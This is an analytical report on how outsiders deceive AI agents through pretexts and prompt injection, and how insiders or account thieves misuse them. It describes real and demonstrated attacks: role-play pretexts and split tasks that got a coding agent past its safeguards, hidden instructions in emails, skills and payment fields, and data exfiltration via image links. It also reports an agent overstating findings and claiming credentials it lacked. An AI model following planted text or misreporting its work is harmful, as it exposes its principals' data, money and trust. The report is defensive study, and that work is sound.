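# Social engineering of AI agents and insider misuse of them: the public evidence and the proposed means of detection

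## What counts as deceiving an agent and what counts as insider misuse

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as email, file storage, payments or code, to carry out a task for someone. Organisations connect agents to mailboxes, customer records and internal systems to do office work with little supervision. An outsider may try to trick an agent into handing over data or money, much as fraudsters trick staff. An employee, or a thief who has stolen an employee's login, may also use the agent against the organisation that runs it. Security specialists already had terms for most of this, including "social engineering", "confused deputy" and "insider threat", but they coined them for people and conventional programs, and the terms do not always fit agents exactly.

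Even "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that the system keeps track of earlier turns and makes plans. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) distinguishes agentic systems, which can act without a person stepping in, from generative AI, which produces text or images for people to use.

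### How an office agent reads, decides and acts

Suppose a finance manager has an agent that reads her mail and can send files. She asks it to find the quarterly figures and send them to the auditors. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, her request and the relevant messages from her mailbox into one text. The model then continues that text. It may write ordinary prose or a tool call, which is a structured line that names an action and its details, such as sending a particular file to a particular address. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the job is finished.

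The model has no credentials of its own. The harness uses the manager's credentials, or those of an account the company created for the agent, so the mail server receives a valid request from an account that is allowed to send files. The request doesn't show whether the manager asked for the file to be sent or the model was following a line in somebody's email.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model has no dependable way to tell instructions from data, because it draws no internal distinction between them and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the field as data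 whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can lower the risk by marking some passages as data and training a model to give them less weight, but David C thinks they may never remove it.

What the agent should do with this text depends on who its principals are. A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow, and most agents have more than one. Chu ranks the developer first, then the operator that deploys the agent, then the user. Below them all is the environment, which includes web pages, incoming mail and the output of tools. When instructions conflict, the agent should follow the higher-ranked source. Chu argues that most agents in practice place high trust in material from the environment, and traces every attack on the use of tools in a survey of 116 papers to this one fault. Chu sorted the papers alone and no second reader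 checked the coding, so the claim that every attack has this cause is one researcher's judgement, though it agrees with David C's account of the mechanism. In the office example, an email from the auditors belongs to the environment, so the agent can use it to learn what the auditors want but not as authorisation for anything.

The finance manager's agent is also risky by a common rule of thumb. The Frontier Model Forum repeats practitioners' warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that reads a mailbox and sends files has all three.

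### Social engineering, with an agent as the target

Social engineering of people is fraud by pretext, such as when a caller claims to be from the IT department or someone posing as a director says a payment must be made before noon. Social engineering of an agent likewise means getting it to act against its principal by misleading it about identity, authority, purpose, urgency or prior agreement.

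Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, offers a stricter test. An attempt must have an adversarial purpose, include a misleading representation about something the task depends on, and be intended to influence the agent through a social cue, such as an official role, the apparent agreement of several sources or an earlier promise. The sender may be a person, a script or another agent. An attempt still counts if the agent refuses it. Honest errors, honest disagreement and legitimate appeals to authority do not count. If the evidence does not establish the sender's purpose, Boots records the case as indeterminate. Strictly applied, that rule would leave many real incidents unclassified, because investigators often have the message but know little about who wrote it.

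A true statement can be used to mislead an agent. In one of Boots's illustrations, a research service correctly gives its name and registration, then wrongly claims that being registered entitles it to approve a publication.

Much of the social engineering used on people carries over to agents. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker acts for an employer but deals with strangers, some of whom lie. A sensible employer expects some of the lies to succeed and caps the refunds that any one worker can give. The familiar pretexts may also work on agents. Boots takes authority, consensus and obligation from research on human persuasion and scams.

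An agent receives text, metadata and the responses of other services, and Boots cautions that a disguise that works on a person may not work on an agent. Only experiments can settle which cues matter. In Boots's test of agents deceiving agents, an appeal to an earlier agreement had a large effect, while a claim of authority added nothing detectable. Saying that someone "deceived" an agent therefore describes what the sender did and how the agent then behaved, without implying that the agent held a belief or felt trust.

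### Prompt injection, with and without a story

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an agent reads so that it treats them as orders. The term dates from 2022. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a direct form, in which the user types the hostile instructions, from an indirect form, in which an attacker plants them in a web page, a document or an email that the agent later retrieves. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of phishing emails written to get agents that monitor a mailbox to download malware.

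An injection may contain no deceptive story. David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV ordering the model to approve it. The candidate has concealed the line from human readers, but it makes no claim about who is writing or why. It only gives an order, in a document that the model should not take orders from. Deception can also occur without an injection. A customer who tells a refund agent that last week's refund never arrived may be lying, but has planted no instruction and is using the channel meant for customers.

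Many attacks do both. Boots gives the example of a report from another agent that contains a false statement that the user has approved an action and an instruction to go ahead. OpenAI describes a real attack email that outside researchers reported to it in 2025. The email looked like a routine follow-up on office business and assured the assistant that it already had authorisation to process staff details. OpenAI says the attack worked half the time when tested with one particular user request. It also says that early injections were blunt commands and that the most effective real ones now increasingly resemble social engineering. OpenAI is well placed to see such attacks, but it published no counts with the claim.

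The sources disagree on how prompt injection relates to social engineering. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a type of social engineering. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) places indirect prompt injection among one-way attacks from outside, and social engineering in a separate family of threats that arise from an agent's interactions. Boots treats the two as overlapping, which fits the cases best, since the hidden line in the CV is only an injection and the refund story is only a lie. The choice affects any tally of incidents, because an analyst who follows OpenAI's usage would count the CV as social engineering and one who follows Boots would not.

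The difference between a blunt command and a plausible story also affects defence. A filter may catch a blunt command, although David C warns that attackers can reword one in endless ways. OpenAI argues that a plausible story is much harder to catch because the filter has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

### The confused deputy

Both kinds of attack exploit a weakness that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so the engineers gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing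 file entered that name. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it for them. In Hardy's example, a user got a compiler to write to a billing file that the user could not access directly, without anyone breaking into the system. Hardy argued that the compiler ran with both its own authority and the user's, and could not indicate which it was using for a given action. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, and did not have one.

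The finance manager's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has her authority over the files and handles requests from people who don't. The agent's problem is harder to fix because its instructions all arrive as text, whereas the compiler's two authorities arrived through separate channels. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused agent can do. He also passes on the rule that a model processing material from some party should drop to that party's privileges. While reading a stranger's email, the agent should have no more access to the payroll than the stranger has. The rule is simple, but it would also stop the agent from doing some of the work the manager wanted it for.

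This kind of confusion also makes the records unreliable. TechInformed reported that guidance from the Australian agency and its Five Eyes partners includes a scenario in which someone with few privileges manipulates a trusted agent into doing what that person could not do directly. The action runs under the agent's identity, and the audit log may look legitimate.

### Insiders and hijacked accounts

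*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives a definition that suits most purposes. An insider is a person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or inside knowledge of them. This includes contractors, suppliers and former staff. The insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access or knowledge to do harm, knowingly or not. CISA separates intentional insiders, who act for gain or out of grievance, from unintentional ones, who are either negligent (they know the rules and ignore them) or accidental (they make a mistake). It also lists insiders who collude with an outsider, and third parties such as vendors.

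CISA has no separate category for a hijacked account, where an outsider controls an employee's device or credentials and so appears to be staff. It classes an employee who clicks on a phishing link as an accidental insider, but does not count the intruder who then uses the login as an insider. Practitioners usually give hijacked accounts their own category. TechTarget's *6 types of insider threats and how to prevent them* reports the research firm Ponemon's division of insiders into negligent, malicious and compromised. Morey Haber of the security vendor BeyondTrust uses the same division in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). This division is more useful for detection because the organisation sees the same valid credentials in every case and has to work out which kind of person is using them.

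All three forms can occur with the office agent. A malicious employee tells it to gather the client files a week before resigning. A careless employee connects it to the whole shared drive when the task needs only one folder. A thief signs in with a stolen password and asks it where the contracts are.

Official guidance does not yet cover employees who work through an agent. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new material on AI concerns its use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld noted that this means deception aimed at employees, and that the guide leaves out the risk from AI systems inside the organisation. Some practitioners would count the agents themselves as insiders, as Rex Booth, security chief at the vendor SailPoint, did in comments to Security Magazine. CISA's definition refers to persons, and there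 is good reason to keep it that way, because an agent that obeys a thief has no grievance or motive to investigate, and calling it the insider draws attention away from the thief. An agent that pursues its own aims without being deceived by a human is also called an insider threat, but that is a different problem.

### Four cases

The table sorts the situations by who is the target of the deception and who has a right to the access.

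| Case | Target of the deception | Holder of legitimate access | With the office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider deceives the agent | The agent | The agent and its principal; the outsider has none | A stranger writes as the company's auditor and asks for the payroll file |
| A user lies to the agent about the purpose | The agent | The user, within limits, and the agent | An employee says a salary list is for an approved review and wants it for private reasons |
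| An employee misuses the agent | The employer; the agent receives a plain order | The employee and the agent | A salesperson about to resign has the agent collect every client file |
| An outsider takes over an employee's account and then uses the agent | The agent, and every check that relies on the login | The employee and the agent; the outsider has only stolen credentials | A thief signed in as the salesperson asks for the same client files |

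Lying to an agent and misusing it can be hard to tell apart, and one employee might do both. A user needs to lie only when the agent, or a rule around it, would have refused a truthful request. A lie also leaves evidence, because the false purpose stays in the record of the conversation, whereas a plain order to collect client files may look like ordinary work. The lying user need not be an employee. Chu's threat model includes the malicious user as a "semi-trusted principal", someone with real but limited access, such as the customer with the refund story.

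The table has no separate row for carelessness because the harm usually comes through someone else. An employee who connects an entire shared drive to an agent deceives nobody, but a stranger who deceives the agent by email can then reach many more files.

### Identity, evidence and permission

Boots separates three questions that a single message often raises together: who is speaking, what supports the claim, and whether the action is permitted. In the paper's opening example, an organisation asks its agent to draft a brief about an event, and a second agent offers to check the facts. The second agent later claims to be in charge of verification, says that the facts are in order and presses for the brief to go out at once, citing the earlier agreement to work together. Even if the second agent is who it claims to be, that does not show that anyone checked the facts. The organisation's agent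 would also lack permission to publish a fully checked brief, because the organisation had approved only a draft.

The four cases go wrong in different ways. An identity check, if there is one, would catch the stranger posing as an auditor. A real auditor would pass that check, but the manager might still not have approved the release of the payroll. The employee who invented a review is who they say they are, but their claim is unsupported. The thief with the stolen login passes any check on the account, though the account belongs to someone else. The departing salesperson is using their own identity and may make no claim that could be tested, so the only question is whether they had permission. That is hard to judge because access rules commonly state which files someone may open but seldom for what purpose.

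Boots also scores the agent's judgement, the action it requests and the action that takes place as separate outcomes. An agent may get every fact right and still ask to publish without approval, and a permission check outside the model may then block the request. Attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the agent takes the forbidden action, depend heavily on which outcome a study counts. A study that counts requests will report a higher rate than one that counts completed actions, even if the agents behaved identically.

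## Reported cases of agents deceived by outsiders

### Confirmed attacks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of users breaking into organisations with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

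The operators connected Claude Code to ordinary penetration-testing tools, which security firms use to probe a client's defences, and to machines on which it could run commands. The agent started with no access to the victims' systems, but gained more access as it found passwords and certificates and tried them on further systems. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example from its report, the agent spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in.

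Claude's training should have made it refuse to help with the attacks, but the operators told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of the agent. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the instance doing it couldn't see the wider plan. Anthropic calls the operators' role-play "social engineering" of the model. The operators lied about their purpose, and the lie got the agent to break its developer's rules.

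The pretext worked long enough for the operators to start the campaign. Anthropic says it detected them because the attack was sustained, so by its account the pretext itself did not give them away. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than people could type. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. It does not say how long the operators had been at work before it detected them. It also gives no evidence for the attribution to China and none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other analysts check its account. It does report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to verify everything.

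A much less skilled attacker used nearly the same pretext, and the evidence came from outside the AI companies. In June 2026 the malware research group OALABS published findings from more than 1,000 sessions in which one person used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to break into at least 14 companies. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the attacker ran the agents from a hacked server belonging to an acquaintance of the researchers, who noticed the intrusion and gave them the attacker's entire working folder. The logs included his prompts, which were vague and full of typing errors, along with the tool calls and the models' reasoning. He claimed to be running an authorised red-team exercise, a break-in test that the target pays for. Claude objected nine times in all and Codex once.

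Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the agents objected mostly when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. They often replied that this was unlikely to be part of a legitimate exercise. He eventually got a list of suggestions anyway, though the logs don't confirm that he profited. The pattern suggests that a claim of authorised testing works only for requests that a real tester might make. The logs are better evidence on that point than Anthropic's summary of the espionage case, because they show what the attacker asked for and where the agents objected.

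Instagram's High Touch Support is an AI-assisted service for people locked out of their accounts, and it could send a password-reset link to an email address. *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI* (Cawley, 2026) describes how attackers pretended to be locked-out owners. The system did not properly check whether the address they gave belonged to the account, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. It sent them the link, which let them set a new password and sign in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

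404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* made the method public and reported the hackers' claims alongside a run of account takeovers, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected. They date the breach from 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, more than six weeks later. The newsletter *this week in security* reported the total as "at least" 20,225, but Meta's letter to Nebraska calls its count for that state an upper bound, because some people who reset a password may have been the accounts' real owners.

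Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding links, and will repair the address check before relaunching. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says attacks reportedly continued after the company announced a fix. Press headlines describe a chatbot that handed over accounts on request, while Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly" and blames a bug in a separate piece of code. These descriptions are compatible. The tool was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because the attackers falsely claimed to own the accounts and the check outside the model that should have exposed the claim did not work.

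In another case, on 4 May 2026, an attacker took money directly by sending a coded message on X. It led Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, an agent that handles cryptocurrency, to transfer three billion tokens out of a wallet. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the founder of Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, said nobody at xAI administered the wallet and Grok's X account controlled it entirely. By that description, the wallet's safety depended on what an outsider could get Grok to post. Bankr says about 80 per cent of the funds have come back and the rest is in dispute.

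Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a criminal attack on an AI vendor. The vendor ran an automated sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, for evaluations. A Russian-speaking actor who had stolen from hotel-booking and financial platforms planted instructions in the sandbox, which then disclosed the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys for paid access to several companies' models.

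The actor immediately began using the stolen keys to run its attacks. Anthropic notes that stolen keys give thieves free computing and also hide them, because the activity appears under the key owner's name. In a follow-on campaign, the actor used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in about four days. It wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every route it tried failed. Anthropic does not say how many of the thirty companies lost credentials. It also does not say whether the planted instructions included a pretext, so the case is a confirmed prompt injection but not clearly social engineering.

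### Researchers' demonstrations

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions from an organisation's own emails, files and chats. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, showed that an outsider could extract that material by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how Copilot, while drawing sources together as it normally does, followed instructions in the email and collected other internal data. Copilot then put the data in the address of an image that loaded automatically, and one of Microsoft's own services carried the request out of the organisation. The email also got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.

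EchoLeak was mainly an injection attack, with little pretence beyond an email that Copilot handled as ordinary correspondence. It is relevant here because it showed how much a stranger could reach with one message. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5, although both describe a flaw that an attacker could use without privileges or any action by the victim.

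Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers published their findings in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers needed to do nothing further. The case study's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it affected a real product, but the term could lead readers to count it as an attack with victims.

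A year after the patch closed the first route, the security company Varonis found another in the enterprise version of the same assistant. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports that the new route exposed emails, login codes and private files, this time after a single click by the user.

In May 2026 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks across a user's Microsoft account with that user's permissions. Users can give it "skills", files of reusable instructions, and many find these online. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user has uploaded a skill for writing a weekly review, and an attacker wrote five of its 81 lines. In those lines the attacker tells the agent that a service creates document previews for the review. To use the supposed service, the agent collects links that let anyone download the user's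 files and puts the links in a Teams message to the user. When the user opens the message, the links go to the attacker.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. But PromptArmor found that it sent messages to the user's own account without approval. The designers may have thought these messages harmless because only the user would receive them. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, also singles out the combination of unapproved messages and images that load from outside.

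The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models tested, leaked more documents than the automatic setting because it searched more thoroughly for recent work. Five trials of one injection show that the weakness is real but give little evidence of how often other attempts would succeed. PromptArmor described the weakness as a risk of the design rather than a specific bug, and advised administrators to reduce permissions or block file downloads. Blocking downloads also stops people from opening the files in other applications.

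PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw in Cowork. A skill produced a genuine report comparing two documents while its hidden code took commands from an attacker's server. Pressing the stop button did not end the attack. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw.

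The Dutch bank Bunq has an assistant in its app that answers questions about a customer's transactions. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a demonstration in which they sent a customer two cents with instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then show the customer a convincing phishing message. The customer would have had good reason to believe the message because it appeared inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, says it helped Bunq secure the assistant.

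### Recurring pretexts

In the confirmed attacks, the attackers often claimed authority they did not have. The espionage group claimed to work for security firms, the attacker in the OALABS logs claimed to have a client's permission, and the Instagram hijackers claimed to own the accounts. In each case the agent, or the system around it, acted on the claim without conclusive evidence. A coding agent cannot easily find out whether a company has hired someone to test its network, but Meta already had the email addresses it needed to check the hijackers' claims.

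A claim of authority usually comes with a plausible business reason. Legitimate security testing involves many of the same actions as a break-in, so a developer whose agent refused all such work would turn away legitimate customers. Ahmed mentions a similar excuse in a theft of data from the Mexican government, where the attackers said they were hunting for a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay for reports of flaws. In the Cowork demonstration, the preview service gave the agent a more mundane reason to collect download links, one that fitted the user's task.

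Attackers can also make their text look like routine system output or reference material. In the Bunq test, the instructions arrived as a transaction record, and in the Cowork test they were in a skill file among legitimate lines of similar length. This disguise suits an outsider who can only leave text for the agent to read, while one who can talk to the agent directly has more use for a claim about who they are.

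The espionage group also split a harmful job into parts that looked innocent. This weakens any check that examines one request at a time, because scanning a network or testing a password can be legitimate work. A reviewer can see the harm only by looking at the requests together, and even then it may depend on whose network it is. Consistent with this, Anthropic attributes its detection to the sustained activity and mentions no single request that gave the group away.

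These pretexts often overlap, and there are too few cases here to rank them by how well they work. The fixes also differ in how much they address. Microsoft's patch for EchoLeak closed one route by which data could leave, while Meta's planned address check would expose anyone posing as the owner, whatever their story. Banning the espionage group's accounts stopped the group from using them. Anthropic also says it improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks, but gives no measure of whether a similar story would still work.

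### What is missing from the record

Case reports omit most failed attacks. An agent that ignores a planted instruction may leave nothing to investigate, and a researcher whose injection fails has little reason to publish. Hostile text can also turn up without a known victim. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Such a find shows that someone attempted an attack, but not how often such attacks succeed.

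Successful attacks can also be missing, because each way of finding them tends to catch certain kinds of attacker. Anthropic learns only of the users its own safeguards and investigators catch, which limits even its larger collections, such as a study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Outside researchers find attackers who leave their logs exposed. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* draws on a large set of such files, which hackers had exposed online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The attacker in the OALABS case even asked Claude to help edit a CV that contained his full name, Help Net Security reported. A careful criminal who made a modest number of requests could escape both kinds of search.

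Companies choose which cases to publish and how to describe them. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. PromptArmor and Blue41 sell protection against the attacks they demonstrate, so they have a reason to publicise the ones that work. Meta's notice to a state regulator is more useful for establishing dates and numbers than for determining who was to blame.

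Customers often cannot check a provider's claim that nobody has exploited a flaw. In ShadowLeak, another demonstration, researchers planted hidden instructions in an email to get ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send out data from a connected Gmail inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request carrying the data came from the provider's servers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its computers. For an attack of that kind, the reliability of the provider's claim depends on what it logged and how thoroughly it investigated.

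## Reported cases of insiders and hijacked staff accounts

An AI agent is meant to follow orders from an employee's account. An employee, or a thief who has taken over the account, therefore does not have to get the agent to act on a stranger's message, as an outsider does. There is little public evidence of either kind of misuse. The largest case is a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange in which the attackers used one of the company's own AI tools. The other evidence is a security vendor's test and a few cases in which an insider altered an AI system or allegedly asked one for help.

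### The theft from Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026 and published an initial report on the theft five days later. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters story, begins its chronology in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet development team downloaded a software tool that hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the incident told Reuters that the hackers had advertised the malicious version so that it appeared above the real one in search results. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* adds that the engineer was looking for an AI coding tool.

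Binance later detected this infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and who else was on the wallet team.

Their next target was a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. In *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company messaged the engineer on a recruitment platform in September. The engineer went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the company's supposed chief executive. The recruiters then asked the engineer to download a coding test, which contained malware. Neither Reuters nor Constantin mentions any alert at Binance at this stage.

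On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Reuters counts three engineers in the whole operation, so one of these two would be the engineer from June. If so, the attackers compromised that person again after Binance had replaced the engineer's computer and credentials. Onchain Diary reports that the attackers also found a deployment token, a credential for putting software onto the company's servers. The theft came nine days after these takeovers, and again neither Reuters nor Constantin mentions an alert in that time.

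On 29 October the attackers worked from one wallet developer's computer with credentials stolen from the other developer. They ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets, and within four minutes they had moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five wallets connected to the internet. They then took bitcoin and other currencies. An internal alert about large transfers prompted Binance to investigate and then suspend withdrawals, freeze tokens and remove the attackers' permissions. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and the attackers were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first theft.

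According to the public record, therefore, Binance detected the first and last intrusions but nothing in the four months between them. Binance told Reuters that it had detected and prevented 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea during 2026. Its monitoring evidently caught many threats, but the attackers needed only one engineer's infection to go unnoticed.

Binance has promised to cover all customers' losses. Its *Security Incident Update*, dated 30 October, put the frozen assets at about $3 billion. The later report put the assets frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, a figure that Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) describes as subject to reconciliation and market prices.

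### What Binance has disclosed about the AI tool

The notice of 30 October gives a compromised engineer's laptop as the cause and does not mention an AI tool. The tool first appears in the report of 3 November, and Reuters and Constantin each give it only a phrase or two. Neither names it or describes what it was for, which model it used, what it was allowed to read and do, or how it helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others. It is unclear whether the tool was an agent or a chatbot with access to internal documents.

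This short description could fit several different events. The attackers may have used the engineer's hijacked login to give the tool ordinary requests, which would make this a simple case of someone using a workplace agent through a stolen account. They may have planted material that the tool then acted on with its own permissions, which would make the tool a confused deputy. Or they may have exploited the tool as they would any other program with wide access, without involving the language model.

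The remedy depends on which of these happened. If someone used a stolen login to give the tool instructions, a record of the requests might have exposed the thief, and narrower permissions would have limited what the thief could reach. If planted material misled the tool, the remedy would have been some separation between the material it read and the actions it could take. If the attackers exploited an ordinary software flaw, a patch would fix it. Until Binance publishes more, the case is good evidence that an internal AI tool can play a part in a very large theft, but it offers little evidence of how this one did.

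Some coverage gives the tool a larger role than the chronology supports. Constantin writes in the opening sentence that the attackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets, but by the dates in the same article they used it nine days before the theft, and the article connects it only to the two developers' systems. Makhana Mornings cautions that Binance's report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. The report is also preliminary, and Binance's account has not yet been independently reviewed.

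Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element of the Binance hack. In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal listed the other elements: a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Segal thinks people have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI models but have seldom asked what hackers can do with the AI tools companies already run. Segal called the hack the first large incident to raise that second question publicly.

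The list of older techniques is persuasive, since attackers used all of them before language models were common. The claim that few people had asked the question is less persuasive, because the question had already come up with EchoLeak in 2025 and with the attack on an AI vendor's sandbox that Anthropic described in September 2026. The new element in the Binance case is the scale of the loss. The tool's novelty does not show that the attackers needed it, because nobody outside the investigation knows whether they could have reached the wallet developers by other means.

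Segal also said that Binance, or any employer, might learn of such an infection late, because an engineer who suspects an interview was fake can report it only by admitting to having looked for another job, perhaps on a company laptop. Segal had no information on whether this had happened at Binance, but argued that the incentive to stay silent exists at every company. Segal proposed that employers promise in advance not to punish staff who report such a mistake. Segal also advised running unvetted code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards, because this works even if the engineer doesn't spot the fraud. Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, but neither recommendation requires buying it.

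The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea has denied it. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Reuters that fake job interviews are a well-known technique, and that experts and officials have warned for years that North Korean and other hackers use them. The method fits the FBI's attribution, but other groups use it too.

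This case involves hijacked staff accounts rather than malicious employees, by the definitions set out earlier. Nothing in the published reports suggests that any of the engineers meant to help. The clearest social engineering in the case targeted a person, the engineer who sat through the interviews.

### A vendor's test of an employee working through an agent

In mid-2026 DTEX, Barnhart's employer, which sells software that monitors staff computers for insider threats, published a test of how an employee could use Claude Cowork to steal company data. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, a different product from the Microsoft Copilot Cowork that PromptArmor attacked. DTEX's researchers played the employee, and no company lost any data. They used the agent as Anthropic had designed it to be used, and CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* notes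 that they did not exploit a software bug.

DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* describes two simulations in detail. Both began on a phone, with a feature called Dispatch that relays a user's instructions to the agent on the user's work computer. In the first simulation, the agent used a browser plugin to open Salesforce, a service where companies keep customer records. It had Salesforce's own AI agent summarise sales that the company was at risk of losing, then pasted the summary into a new draft email in Outlook. The employee would not have had to log in again, because the plugin worked in a Salesforce session that was already open. DTEX says login checks are often the biggest obstacle to automating such a task.

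In the second simulation, the agent put selected files in an archive and transferred it through the Cowork application to Anthropic's file service. DTEX found that the agent could also reach the user's email, company data in SharePoint and OneDrive (Microsoft's services for storing shared files), and every file the user could open on the computer.

CyberScoop reports that the researchers used simple, single-turn prompts and took 10 to 30 minutes each time to prepare the data for removal. DTEX itself reports 24 minutes for the Salesforce task and 10 minutes for the archive. Alex Desmond, the company's director of insider threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that similar activity had taken a couple of hours six months earlier.

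DTEX published no measurements to support its comparison with six months earlier, and it did not time a person doing the same jobs by hand. An employee who already had Salesforce open could probably copy a summary into an email in well under 24 minutes. The practical benefit of the agent to a dishonest employee is that it can work while the employee is elsewhere and do steps that the employee might lack the skill or patience to do.

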